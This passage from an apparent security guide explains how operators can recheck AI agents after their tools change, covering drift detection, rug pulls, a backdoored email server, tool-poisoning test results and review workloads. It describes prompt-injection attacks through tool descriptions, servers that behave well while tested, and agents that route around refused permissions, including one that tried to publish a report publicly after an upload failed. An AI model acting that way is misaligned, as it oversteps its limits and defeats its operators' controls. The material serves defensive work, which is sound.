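A weather tool's forecasts should change from day to day. For tools like this, the operator can test parts of the answer that should stay fixed, such as the units, the place name and the range of possible temperatures. A date far in the past is also a useful test input if the tool accepts one. Treating these daily changes as noise weakens the check. In the later *ProbeID* study, one weather tool varied so much that the distance check accepted a version with every answer altered.

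In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) reduced false alarms by first deciding which facts matter. Their system, SkillGuard, reads an agent's skill and identifies what it needs to work, such as a particular web address or package version. It ignores the same details in a comment or an example. Checking every detail gave false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed. SkillGuard gave none in 599 such cases, and with the best model it found 76% of known harmful changes. These changes broke skills but weren't attacks. A reviewer can still apply the same idea to a tool's responses by marking the fields that the agent or the security property depends on.

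Tools that use a language model to write their answers need a different test, because even an unchanged model may word the same answer in several ways. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares batches of outputs collected at different times. It measures the difference between two batches, then shuffles the outputs between them many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. The tests showed that supposedly identical models could behave differently across providers, and over time at a single provider.

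### What repeated tests cost

The time needed depends mostly on how fast the tool responds. In the later *ProbeID* study, 512 calls to a local tool took 0.66 seconds, while 96 calls to a weather service took about 4.2 minutes. Recording the banks for the four servers in the agent test took 76,174 calls, and setting up the equality check took as many again. That many calls could be impractical if a supplier charges for each one or limits how many can be made.

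Stopping early saves most of the calls when a tool has changed completely. A version of the distance check that looked at the results after 8, 16, 32 and more calls rejected such tools after an average of eight. Confirming that a local tool was unchanged took 128 calls on average, so routine checks still use more calls. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), an earlier project that monitored five hosted models with a standard set of tests stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

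### Harm that never appears in the response

The backdoor in `postmark-mcp`, which copied emails to a stranger, would have passed every test that checked only the tool's responses. To detect this kind of harm, the operator has to observe what the tool does as well as what it returns.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks for servers that run on the operator's own machine. It makes test calls before the agent uses a server. It then runs the server in a restricted environment that records its actions, including file and network access, and blocks any outside the permitted scope. After a number of real calls, it compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour. In tests of rug pulls across six models, the test calls caught 25% of attacks on average, the restricted environment 47% and the comparison 18%.

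The system wrongly rejected between 2% and 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model, and its test calls used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a server's normal use. Zhou and colleagues also mark each test call as a test. A hostile server could read the marker and behave well until the real calls begin, so an operator who copies the method should leave out the marker.

Even a record of network addresses might have missed the `postmark-mcp` backdoor, because the tool was supposed to contact an email service and could have sent the hidden copy of each email through that same service. A better test would be to send a message to an address the company owns and check the email service's own list of recipients. The support company can test `create_invitation` the same way if the calendar service shows everyone who received an invitation.

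With a remote server, the operator can't see what the supplier does with the data after receiving it. The operator can partly test this by giving an invented customer an email address that appears nowhere else and watching the mailbox. If a stranger writes to the address, it has leaked, though the message may not reveal which system leaked it. An empty mailbox shows very little, since whoever took the data may never write to the address.

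## Decide what to check again, and check it

A mismatched fingerprint or a changed answer doesn't show whether the security property still holds. Repeating every check after every change would be the safest way to find out, but reading code and attacking an agent hundreds of times can take days, and suppliers may change something every week. So the operator has to work out which earlier results each change has put in doubt.

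### From a change to a list of checks

A reviewer can work through five steps.

1. Describe the change by its effect on the agent's rules. It may add a rule, remove one, drop a condition from one, or send data to a new recipient. "The supplier updated the server" is too vague to analyse.
2. List the properties that it could break. Additions threaten "never" properties, and removals threaten "always" properties.
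3. Find the earlier evidence that depended on the part that changed.
4. Choose checks to replace that evidence, starting from the minimum for this kind of change.
5. Run the checks on the exact version that the agent will use. Record the result, the new baseline and anything that nobody checked.

The third step works only if someone wrote down the dependencies at approval. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists, for each test result, the configuration it applies to, its expiry date and what it depends on. A change then invalidates only some of the evidence. Srivastava has not tested whether the register improves decisions, but keeping it takes little work. The support agent's register on day 40 could look like this.

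| Evidence from day 0 | What it depends on | After the calendar server arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Flow analysis of the tools | Every tool's rule | Run again |
| The server refuses other ticket numbers | The ticket server's code and settings | Keep, because the fingerprints match |
| Replies contain no links or remote images | The code of `reply_to_customer` | Keep |
| Attack tests of the whole agent | The model, the runtime and all text in the context | Run again |

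Old evidence can be genuine and unexpired but no longer apply. The day-0 attack tests, for example, accurately describe an agent with three tools, but the company's agent now has four. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) treats whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies as separate questions. Shajari's system follows declared dependencies from a change to the affected evidence, then to the claims it supports, and stops wherever re-evaluation gives the same result. Shajari tested the method on one trading application with a simulated broker. It also can't follow undeclared dependencies, so a reviewer who is unsure whether a test depended on something should assume that it did.

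The change may also happen outside the agent. In one of Shajari's examples, a market disruption invalidates the evidence for a trading agent whose model, tools and credentials have not changed. For the support agent, the equivalent would be a colleague adding payment details to the customer database.

Published lists of triggers for retesting differ on whether a new tool counts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes new tools among the changes that can invalidate earlier evidence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the model, prompts, retrieval method or main documents change, but its list doesn't mention tools. A company that copied the second list could have connected the calendar server without running any tests.

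*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance arguments assume a fairly stable system and people who manage its changes. It recommends tracking the events that invalidate an argument. A changed tool list is one such event, and the program that compares fingerprints can detect it and mark the dependent register entries as out of date.

### The minimum check for each change

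| Change | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| New tool or server | Flow analysis of the whole tool set, calls that the tool must refuse, and attack tests of the agent |
| Rewritten description or schema | A person reads the old and new text side by side; flow analysis if inputs or outputs changed; attack tests |
| New code behind the same definition | Inspection of the changed code, or behavioural probes if the server is remote, and a test of where data goes |
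| Different address or command | The identity of whoever runs the new host or program, its right to receive the data, then the checks for new code |
| Dependency update | Comparison of the installed packages, a search for known flaws and malware, and the tool's refusal tests |
| Wider credentials, or new data behind them | Flow analysis with the new rights and data |
| Removed component | Every "always" property, and every condition that the component enforced |
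| Changed runtime or settings | Tests of each confirmation or block that the runtime enforces, and attack tests |
| New model version | Attack tests, and tests of any other behaviour that the approval relied on |
| Script or skill that the agent added | The checks for a new tool |
| New tool for another agent that this one can call | Flow analysis across both agents |

These checks are minimums. An agent that can move money should be checked more thoroughly than one that reads weather forecasts. If the reviewer can't tell which row applies, a full recheck is sensible.

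### Full and incremental rechecks

A full recheck computes everything the agent can reach from scratch, while an incremental recheck starts from the saved result and adds only what the change makes possible. Both give the same result if the rules are right.

Spera proves how much work a full computation and an incremental check take. With n items that an agent might obtain, m rules and at most k needs per rule, a full computation takes time proportional to n + mk. When someone adds a rule whose needs the agent can't all meet, the incremental check only has to read those needs. If the agent can meet them all, the incremental check can take as long as a full computation in the worst case.

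For 200 items and 200 rules with three needs each, n + mk is only 800, which a computer handles almost instantly, so an operator gains little by making the flow analysis incremental. The time savings come from keeping evidence that is slow to produce, such as code inspections and attack tests, when nothing it depended on has changed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, similarly consider rechecking everything after each change a strong option for small plans, and don't claim that incremental checks are always faster.

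A quick local check is sometimes enough. Let C be everything the agent can reach now, S what the new rule needs and Y what it yields. The agent's reach stays the same if

S ⊄ C or Y ⊆ C.

If the agent lacks something the rule needs, or could already obtain everything the rule yields, a "never" property that held before still holds. Otherwise the software has to continue the rounds from C ∪ Y.

The local check goes wrong when two changes arrive together. Suppose a supplier adds `save_note`, which stores text in a file that only the company can read, and `share_file`, which sends a stored file to any address. One reviewer compares `share_file` with the old baseline and finds that it changes nothing, because the agent has no stored files. Another finds that `save_note` keeps data inside the company. Both are right about the old baseline, but an agent with both tools can send a customer's record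 to a stranger. Approvals should therefore go through one queue, with C updated after each, and the reviewer should recheck any approved rule whose requirements were not all met.

Reviewers can split the work more safely by property than by tool. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that when properties are stated separately, a reviewer can recheck one group without repeating the rest. This is consistent with Spera's result that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together, as long as each reviewer examines the complete agent. For example, one person can check for data leaks while another checks logging, and their results can be combined. But if one examines only the ticket tools and the other only the calendar tools, neither will find a path that uses both.

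A combination can also form over time. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, simulated a network of 16,384 machines whose connections rotated from step to step. No connection crossed between the network's two halves at 93% of moments, yet a signal from one machine could spread to nearly all the others in 14 steps. An agent with a memory has the same problem if it saves a customer's record on Monday and gains a sending tool on Tuesday, even if the lookup tool has been removed by then. The flow analysis has to include everything that stored data could later reach. The support agent avoids this problem only because it starts each ticket with an empty context.

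### Run the flow analysis again

Tracing function calls is a much better check than searching code for forbidden names. Takashita tested both on a trading application whose AI component must never place an order. The old check searched one source file for forbidden words such as `place_order`, but that name didn't occur anywhere in the code, and the functions that placed and sold orders weren't on the list. Takashita planted eight holes, including a call through a renamed function and one through a helper that the component already used. The word search caught two of them, while a program that followed calls from function to function caught all eight.

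Takashita wrote the application, the checker and the holes, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere. A second application, a note-taking program by the same author, was a harder test. The checker first reported that three of the program's 38 exposed functions could reach something dangerous, but 11 could. It had missed one way of sending messages between parts of the program and had not recognised some names with a prefix. After repairs, it found all 11 and caught two newly planted holes. An operator who applies an old flow analysis to a new kind of server should first plant a forbidden path and check whether the analysis finds it.

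Takashita's checker won't run if the code contains a destination that the written map doesn't list. The analysis of an agent's tools should work the same way. If `tools/list` returns a tool with no rule, the analysis should stop with an error, since leaving the tool out would produce a false pass.

A team can store the exported tool list with its code and review changes to it like any other edit, so that someone looks at the difference. *MCP tool surfaces need release review*, a post by the maker of a scanner called Agents Shipgate, gives the example of a support agent. The scanner blocks the agent's release because the list contains a tool for cancelling subscriptions and there is no rule for who must approve its use. The post is a product illustration and reports no measurements. The team has to export the list from the live server, or it will be reviewing an old copy.

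### Replay proofs

Some approvals rest on a formal proof, which software can check again whenever the code changes. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a three-layer method of this kind for skills. Each skill has a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as contacting certain websites or reading a certain folder.

1. A program reads each script without running it and works out every effect that the script could have. It deliberately overestimates. If a script can build and run new code, for example, the program assumes that the script can do anything. All the effects must appear in the manifest.
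2. The runtime passes on a tool call only if the manifest declares the capability that the call uses. It doesn't matter why the model made the call.
3. A search covers every possible session up to a fixed number of calls, looking for one in which something changes in the outside world without a matching entry in the log.

The skill's author ships the results with the skill, but the runtime repeats all three analyses each time it loads the skill and withdraws the "formal" status if any result differs. Code added after the proof should therefore fail this check at the next load.

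In Metere's worked example, a skill fetched and summarised web pages. Its manifest declared two capabilities, contacting one group of websites and reading a cache folder. The first analysis found that the script also wrote to the cache, which was harmless but undeclared. The operator could either add the write to the manifest or rewrite the script. Metere expects this kind of drift to be what the method finds most often in practice, because scripts change and their declarations lag behind.

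The search covered sessions of up to 100 calls. For longer sessions, the method relies on the runtime to compare its log with what has changed while the agent works. The software that Metere published seems unable to search even 100 calls. It replaces the paper's mathematical solver with a program that tries every sequence, and three capabilities plus one "undeclared" option give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of that length. The paper estimates that a program can list every sequence for up to ten capabilities and eight calls. The proof also assumes that the script analysis never misses an effect, but the published version searches for text patterns and can miss one, as Takashita's word search did.

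The proof also shows only that a skill stays within its declared capabilities, while the support company needs to know that data goes only to the right person. If a manifest allowed `create_invitation` to write to any address, the agent could send a customer's record to a stranger without breaking the manifest, so the manifest would have to limit the recipients too. And for a remote server, the customer has no scripts to analyse.

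Zhu and Wang apply proofs to an agent's plan instead of its code. In their example, a deployment agent may select a new build of a program and may direct customers' traffic to it, but must never send traffic to a build that nobody has reviewed. A list of allowed actions accepts each action separately, so it can't stop the agent from doing both without a review.

In one system, a person approves a structured description of the task. Whenever the agent adds, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must supply evidence that the new plan allows nothing beyond the old one. A separate program checks this evidence before the plan takes effect, and checks each action again just before it happens. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last check, the earlier authorisation lapses. An operator could treat a tool's definition as one of these facts, so that a plan made before the definition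 changed would have to be checked again before it continued.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless plan and one that had drifted from the approved task. With a simple list of allowed actions, 33 of the 48 drifted plans reached a forbidden state. A stronger check that had access to the full history and all the planned actions prevented every forbidden state but still let through 11 plans that used outdated authorisations, wider resources or an incomplete combination of subgoals. The full system stopped all 48 drifted plans and completed all 48 harmless ones.

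Zhu and Wang built the small set of tasks themselves, with only 25 distinct structures, so the perfect score is not an estimate of performance in ordinary use. The method needs a finite vocabulary of actions and a checker that every action must pass through. An agent with an unrestricted shell would meet neither condition. Writing such a description looks feasible for the support agent, whose possible actions fit in a short table.

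### Attack the whole agent again

Flow analysis and proofs depend on a model of the agent, and that model may be wrong. Tests of the complete agent can reveal paths missing from it. They can also measure how often the language model follows hostile instructions, which matters when the approval relies partly on the language model resisting them.

Suppose each test uses an attack drawn at random from a defined collection, and the agent fails with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, set this chance to 5%:

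(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were above 0.99%, 300 runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 300 clean runs can exclude such rates with 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs exclude only rates above 9.5%, while 3,000 exclude rates above 0.1%. For n clean runs, the threshold is approximately 3/n.

A rate below 1% may still be too high. If the true rate were 0.5%, the company would see 300 clean runs 22% of the time. An attacker who then opened 300 tickets with similar attacks would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

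The bound applies only to attacks like those in the collection, and real attackers choose their own methods and will prefer ones the tester left out. Repeating the same attack also adds less information than the number of runs suggests. If a tester runs ten attacks 30 times each, the 300 runs give a good estimate of how often those ten attacks succeed. But they count as a sample of only ten from the whole collection, and ten clean results exclude only success rates above 26%.

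In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026) tested 18 models against 45 attacks in 12 setups, 11 of them agent frameworks (libraries for building runtimes) and one a direct connection to a model interface. They connected agents to a normal server and a hostile one, and planted a secret in a shared folder. Most of the attacks were in the hostile server's tool descriptions. The agent tried to do what the attacker wanted in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed that the secret reached the attacker in 12.1% of these successful attacks. That share understates the danger, because many of the hostile tools only recorded the call and sent nothing on.

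The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro. Changing the framework can also matter. Nine of the setups had overall rates between 23% and 26%, but the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine. An operator who updates either the model or the runtime should therefore repeat the attacks on the new combination.

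In practice, the operator has to start the recheck. Eight of the 18 model names had no date in them, so the same name may later refer to a different model. None of the frameworks compared a tool's description with an earlier version. The maintainers of the MCP development kit rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report of rug pulls, replying that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls".

One kind of attack, which hid instructions in invisible characters, failed in all 209 runs. The formula would give an upper limit of 1.4% on its success rate. But the count suggests that all the runs used a single attack on different models and frameworks, so the limit doesn't apply to other attacks that use invisible characters.

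Test results also vary when nothing has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole experiment twice. The overall success rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 6.5% of the individual results changed, which would be about 20 in a set of 300 tests. *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends repeated trials for this reason. Suppose the old agent leaked in none of 300 runs and the new agent leaked in three of 300. If the true rate hadn't changed, all three leaks would still come from the new agent about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the update made things worse. That uncertainty hardly matters for a "never" property, because one confirmed leak shows that the property fails.

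The tester should judge the agent by its tool calls. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the attack as a prompt injection but still carried it out. A test that searched the agent's answers for a warning would have counted all four as passes.

Repeating only the tests that a change could affect would save time, but nobody has a reliable way to choose them. In ordinary software, a tester can see which tests run the changed lines. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects. *CASPER* (2026) prioritizes the groups of tests whose results are most likely to get worse, but leaves changes to tools for future work. Testers can use these methods to decide which tests to run first, but the methods aren't yet a good reason to skip any tests after a tool has changed.

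Past incidents belong in the collection. *Chronicle* (2026) turns a recorded failure into a repeatable test by running new code at chosen points and supplying the recorded answers everywhere else. On six recorded failures, a complete replay gave the same result in each of 20 repetitions without calling a model. The method works well for checking a repair to the code around the model, but it can't show how the model would react to a new description, because it reuses the model's old answers.

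### Finish the calendar server's review

The checks in the first row of the table apply to the calendar server. The flow analysis comes first because it takes little effort. The agent fails it because `create_invitation` can send a customer's record to a stranger. The reviewer can stop there, because even 300 attack tests with no successful attack would not restore a "never" property.

The company could try to control where data goes. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places a program between the agent and its tools, which attaches a list of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When a tool combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations permitted for both. A message that included the customer's record could then reach the customer but not a stranger. The calendar server wouldn't need to change. The paper's claims cover only data movements that the program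 can observe and tools with trustworthy manifests, so the company would have to test what happens when the model paraphrases a record.

Giving the agent a narrower tool is simpler. The calendar supplier controls `create_invitation`, so the company can't change its schema, but the company can run its own small server between the agent and the supplier's server. That small server offers the agent one tool, `book_repair_visit`, which takes the current ticket number and a free time slot. It looks up the customer's address, writes a standard message and calls the supplier's tool. The agent no longer connects directly to the calendar server.

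The reviewer replaces the old rule with the new one and runs the flow analysis again. The new tool sends a standard invitation to the customer whose ticket the agent is handling. Apart from `reply_to_customer`, which can send only to the customer, no rule now lets the model choose both a recipient and a text. The record can't reach a stranger, and the supplier's description no longer enters the model's context.

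This result depends on conditions that the company has to test.

- The company's server rejects every ticket number except the current one, and rejects any extra argument such as an address.
- The agent can't read the calendar credential or reach the supplier by another route.
- The agent can't change the address in the customer's record.
- A booking for an invented customer produces exactly one invitation, and the calendar service lists no other recipient.

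The team then repeats its attack tests, because the model has a new tool and a new description to read. It doesn't need to repeat the tests of the ticket server's refusals, since that server's code and settings haven't changed. If everything passes, the reviewer records a new baseline that lists the four tools, the code of the company's new server, and the calendar service as an approved system that receives names, addresses and appointment times.

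The redesign prevents the agent from inviting a landlord or a building manager to the visit, so a person has to do that. If the company later wants the agent to do it, it will have to change either the tool or the property being checked, and then check again.

### Change control in standards and law

An operator may also have to satisfy an auditor or a regulator. NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, has three controls that closely match this work. CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, and record the decision. CM-4 requires it to analyse those effects before making the change. For systems of moderate or high impact, an addition to CM-4 also requires the organisation to test afterwards that the affected controls still work. CA-7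 requires continuous monitoring, and the organisation chooses what to measure and how often.

A company could clearly put the installation of the calendar server under CM-3. A description that a supplier rewrites on a remote server is harder to place, because nobody inside the company proposed the change or could analyse it beforehand. CM-3 lets each organisation decide which changes to control, so one company might include tool definitions and another might leave them out. The clearest solution is to include them in the list and to treat the runtime's acceptance of a new definition as the change. If the runtime holds new definitions back until someone approves them, the company can carry out the analysis in CM-4 first. If the code changes but the definition doesn't, the company has only the monitoring in CA-7.

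Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to an AI system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a modification. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought takes on the provider's duties.

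These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Papers from earlier in 2026, including Metere's, give the old dates.

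An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an ordinary customer-support agent probably isn't. Suppose the operator of a ranking agent adds a tool that searches applicants' public posts. The agent's purpose is still to rank applicants, but the new data could affect accuracy and bias, and text written by strangers could influence the ranking. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether compliance "is affected", and the Act sets no threshold for that. It also doesn't specify how to treat a change that a supplier makes, without notice, to a tool the provider has already assessed. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, but it exempts suppliers of most free and open-source tools, which would include many MCP servers.

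The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, sets out the methods for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Under the agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

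A plan could cover a known tool, such as a second drug database that goes into use after passing a stated test. It probably couldn't cover "any tool that a server later offers", because nobody could describe or test such a change beforehand. The guidance deals mainly with changes that the maker designs, such as retraining a model or accepting new types of input. It leaves open what happens when an outside supplier changes a tool the device already uses. The maker would have to decide whether the change falls within the plan and, if it doesn't, whether it requires a new submission.

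Other companies can use the same idea for routine updates. The support company could decide in advance to accept a new version of a library in its booking server if the version fixes a published flaw, adds no packages and contacts no new hosts, and the server still passes its refusal tests. Any other version would go to a reviewer.

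## Decide what the agent may do while a change is reviewed

The review of the calendar server might take an afternoon, or a week if the reviewer is away, and tickets keep arriving in the meantime. The decision is easy for `create_invitation`, because the company can hide the new tool and let staff book repair visits by hand, as they did before day 40. It is harder when the change affects a tool the agent already depends on, such as `lookup_customer`, because the agent can answer hardly anyone if the company blocks it.

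### Six choices

| Choice | Security gained | Work lost | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide new tools until approved | The model never reads the new definition and can't call the tool | Only work that the agent couldn't do before | Almost always |
| Block changed tools | No further calls reach the changed tool through the gateway | Everything that depends on that tool | A leak would be serious and people can take over the work |
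| Keep the old version | The agent uses only code that somebody has checked | New features and security fixes | The operator has a copy of the code, and the old version has no serious known flaw |
| Allow read-only use | The tool can't change records or send messages | Bookings, replies and edits | The service itself enforces the limit, and the agent's requests contain nothing sensitive |
| Confine the agent | Even a hostile tool can reach very little | Work that needs live data or the internet | The tool runs on machines that the operator controls |
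| Continue and alert | None until somebody reads the alert | None at first | The property would hold even if the tool did its worst |

A gateway can apply the first two choices to individual tools. MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes a gateway that blocks an approved tool when its hash changes and blocks any tool that appears after the baseline. But when the operator marks a server as trusted, the gateway approves all the tools the server has at that moment, so somebody has to read the tool definitions before then.

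Blocking a tool doesn't stop the agent from trying to finish its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests and the agent carried on with another approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a worse case from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. An operator who blocks a tool should therefore also block other ways of getting the same result, and give the agent a safe alternative. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* recommends writing and testing this fallback before anyone needs it. The support agent's fallback could be to pass the ticket to a person.

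The check that compares tool definitions can also fail. Under Microsoft's draft gateway specification, a call rightly stays blocked while it waits for approval. But if the comparison fails, the software stores the current tools as the new baseline and reports no drift. A failed comparison should block the tools instead.

If the agent keeps read-only access during the review, the operator should enforce that limit with a credential that doesn't allow writes, because the "read-only" label in a tool's definition comes from the server under review. Even then, the agent's requests can leak data and the server's responses can contain injected instructions.

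Confinement protects against more kinds of change than the other choices, but somebody has to maintain it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

An operator can justify "continue and alert" for a tool that reports the weather to an agent with no private data. It would be reckless for `lookup_customer`, because customer records could leak before anyone reads the alert, and reading it later wouldn't recover them.

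### Why a remote service often can't stay at its old version

ChatGPT is an example of how far a customer can go in freezing a remote server. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator approves a server for a company, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and inputs. Later changes to the server don't affect the snapshot until an administrator reviews and publishes them. New tools start switched off, and the administrator sees changes to existing tools beside the old text. For some apps, however, administrators can control who may use the app but not how it handles newly added actions.

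The snapshot freezes only the tool definitions. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer of a public ChatGPT app noticed that upgrading the server for the reviewers would give users the new version before the reviewers had approved it. The reply confirmed that OpenAI locks the tool list at submission, while all calls still go to the live server. The review took about two weeks, during which users had the old descriptions and the new code.

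A customer can keep a remote service at its old version only if the supplier keeps running that version. Some suppliers offer a separate address for each version, and according to the forum reply, teams often keep old tools available for two or three submissions. Even then, the customer has to trust that the code behind the old address stays the same. If the supplier stops running the old version, the customer can only use the new code or disconnect.

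Freezing the definitions can also cause calls to fail if the live server no longer matches the snapshot, and OpenAI doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review. In *MCP App updates / notification*, a developer posting as Shay-NoodleSeed complained that after an update users find that the app "simply stops working". An operator that freezes definitions should set up its own alert for when calls start to fail.

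### What browsers do when an extension wants more

Chrome has a similar rule for browser extensions. Under Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission.

Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains how the browser decides. It compares the warnings for the permissions that the user has already granted with the warnings for those that the update requests, and it disables the extension only if there is a new warning. Four kinds of addition therefore pass without a prompt:

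- permissions that Chrome considers harmless and gives no warning;
- permissions that a broader one already covers, such as access to one Google site when the extension can read them all;
- optional permissions, which the extension must request later;
- permissions that the user once granted, even if a version in between dropped them.

The rule does make people think again. Maddock, in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, describes an update that needed to allow pop-up windows. The only suitable permission also covered settings for the camera, microphone and location. Chrome disabled the extension, and 50,000 users left within a few days, compared with about 700 on a normal day, although Maddock suspects that many of them had already stopped using it. Maddock withdrew the change, but Google took 12 hours to approve the reversal. Because the update was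 harmless, the disruption did not make users any safer.

Keeping the old version running during the review would have been less disruptive. In a design discussion about Firefox on Mozilla's bug tracker, one developer recalled an agreement not to disable the original extension while an update waits for acceptance. A browser can keep running the old version because its code is on the user's machine.

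The rule does not catch an extension that becomes malicious using permissions it already has. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five extensions that had behaved normally since 2018. In mid-2024, an update that reached about 300,000 users made them download and run new code every hour. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) notes that the browsers' automatic updates delivered it. The attackers could then change what the extensions did without issuing another update.

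Attackers can also plan for the rule. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) describes a fake Google Authenticator extension that asked from the start for far more permissions than it needed, apparently so that a later malicious update would need no further approval.

The same gap exists for agents. A rule that paused only tools whose permissions had widened would have caught the support agent's new ability to write to strangers but missed `postmark-mcp`, because a tool that sends email needs no extra permission to send one more copy. Widened permissions are a good reason to pause a tool, but an operator also needs the code comparisons and behavioural probes for tools whose permissions haven't changed.

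### The review load for 200 servers

Whether an operator can afford to block every change depends on how quickly someone can review it. Bharti's registry data allow a rough estimate for a company with 200 servers. At 2.04 description changes per 1,000 servers a day,

200 × 0.00204 × 30 ≈ 12 changes a month.

At 20 minutes each, that is about four hours of work. If the company reviews every changed server record, at 1.47% a day,

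200 × 0.0147 × 30 ≈ 88 changes a month,

which takes about 29 hours.

These registry rates stand in for those of live tools, which may change more often. If tool definitions changed three times as often as registry descriptions, the four-hour estimate would become 12 hours. The 20 minutes per review is also an assumption, and is enough time to compare two texts but not to inspect code or attack the agent. If one change in ten needed four hours and the rest took 20 minutes each, the 88 reviews would take about 62 hours.

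The trackr.live blog post *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* suggests sorting rewritten descriptions by whether the version number also changed. If it did, the change goes into a queue for approval. If it didn't, the security team is alerted at once. This helps decide who looks first, but an attacker can raise a version number as easily as an honest supplier can, so the tool should stay blocked in both cases. The post also advises excluding servers under development from the alerts, because their definitions change all day and people would soon switch the alerts off.

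### Why more approvals can mean less review

A company could share the review work with its users by asking each of them to approve changes as they appear. The evidence on how people answer such requests is discouraging, but most of it comes from prompts about an agent's individual actions, which are quicker and more frequent than reviews of changed tools.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users, which could explain the low overall refusal rate more easily than the decline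 within sessions.

Other studies found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read MCP permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking and 31 in which the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

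**Batching** means reviewing several changes together. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people look harder at a few larger decisions, though plans may also deserve rejection more often. A reviewer who sees several changes at once can also notice a dangerous combination. However, weekly batches would delay a blocked tool or an urgent security fix by three and a half days on average. Reviewing a week's share of the 88 changes would also take nearly seven hours, which is long enough for attention to fade. Short daily batches are a reasonable compromise, with urgent fixes handled separately.

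**Risk tiers** reserve careful review for the changes that could do the most harm. Kraishan recommends fresh consent whenever a server moves to another host, and new tools, wider credentials and new ways to send data out belong in the same tier. The drawback is that someone has to assign the tiers, and a tool in the low tier can become dangerous when the agent gains another one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tested approval systems on simulated approvers, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones "are the ones that matter". The operator should therefore base each tool's tier on what it could do in combination with the agent's other tools, and reassign the tiers after each flow analysis.

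**Automatic approval** lets software decide. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and missed six that a tester had refused. Anthropic sells the product it tested, but the difference between 800 and six is hard to dismiss.

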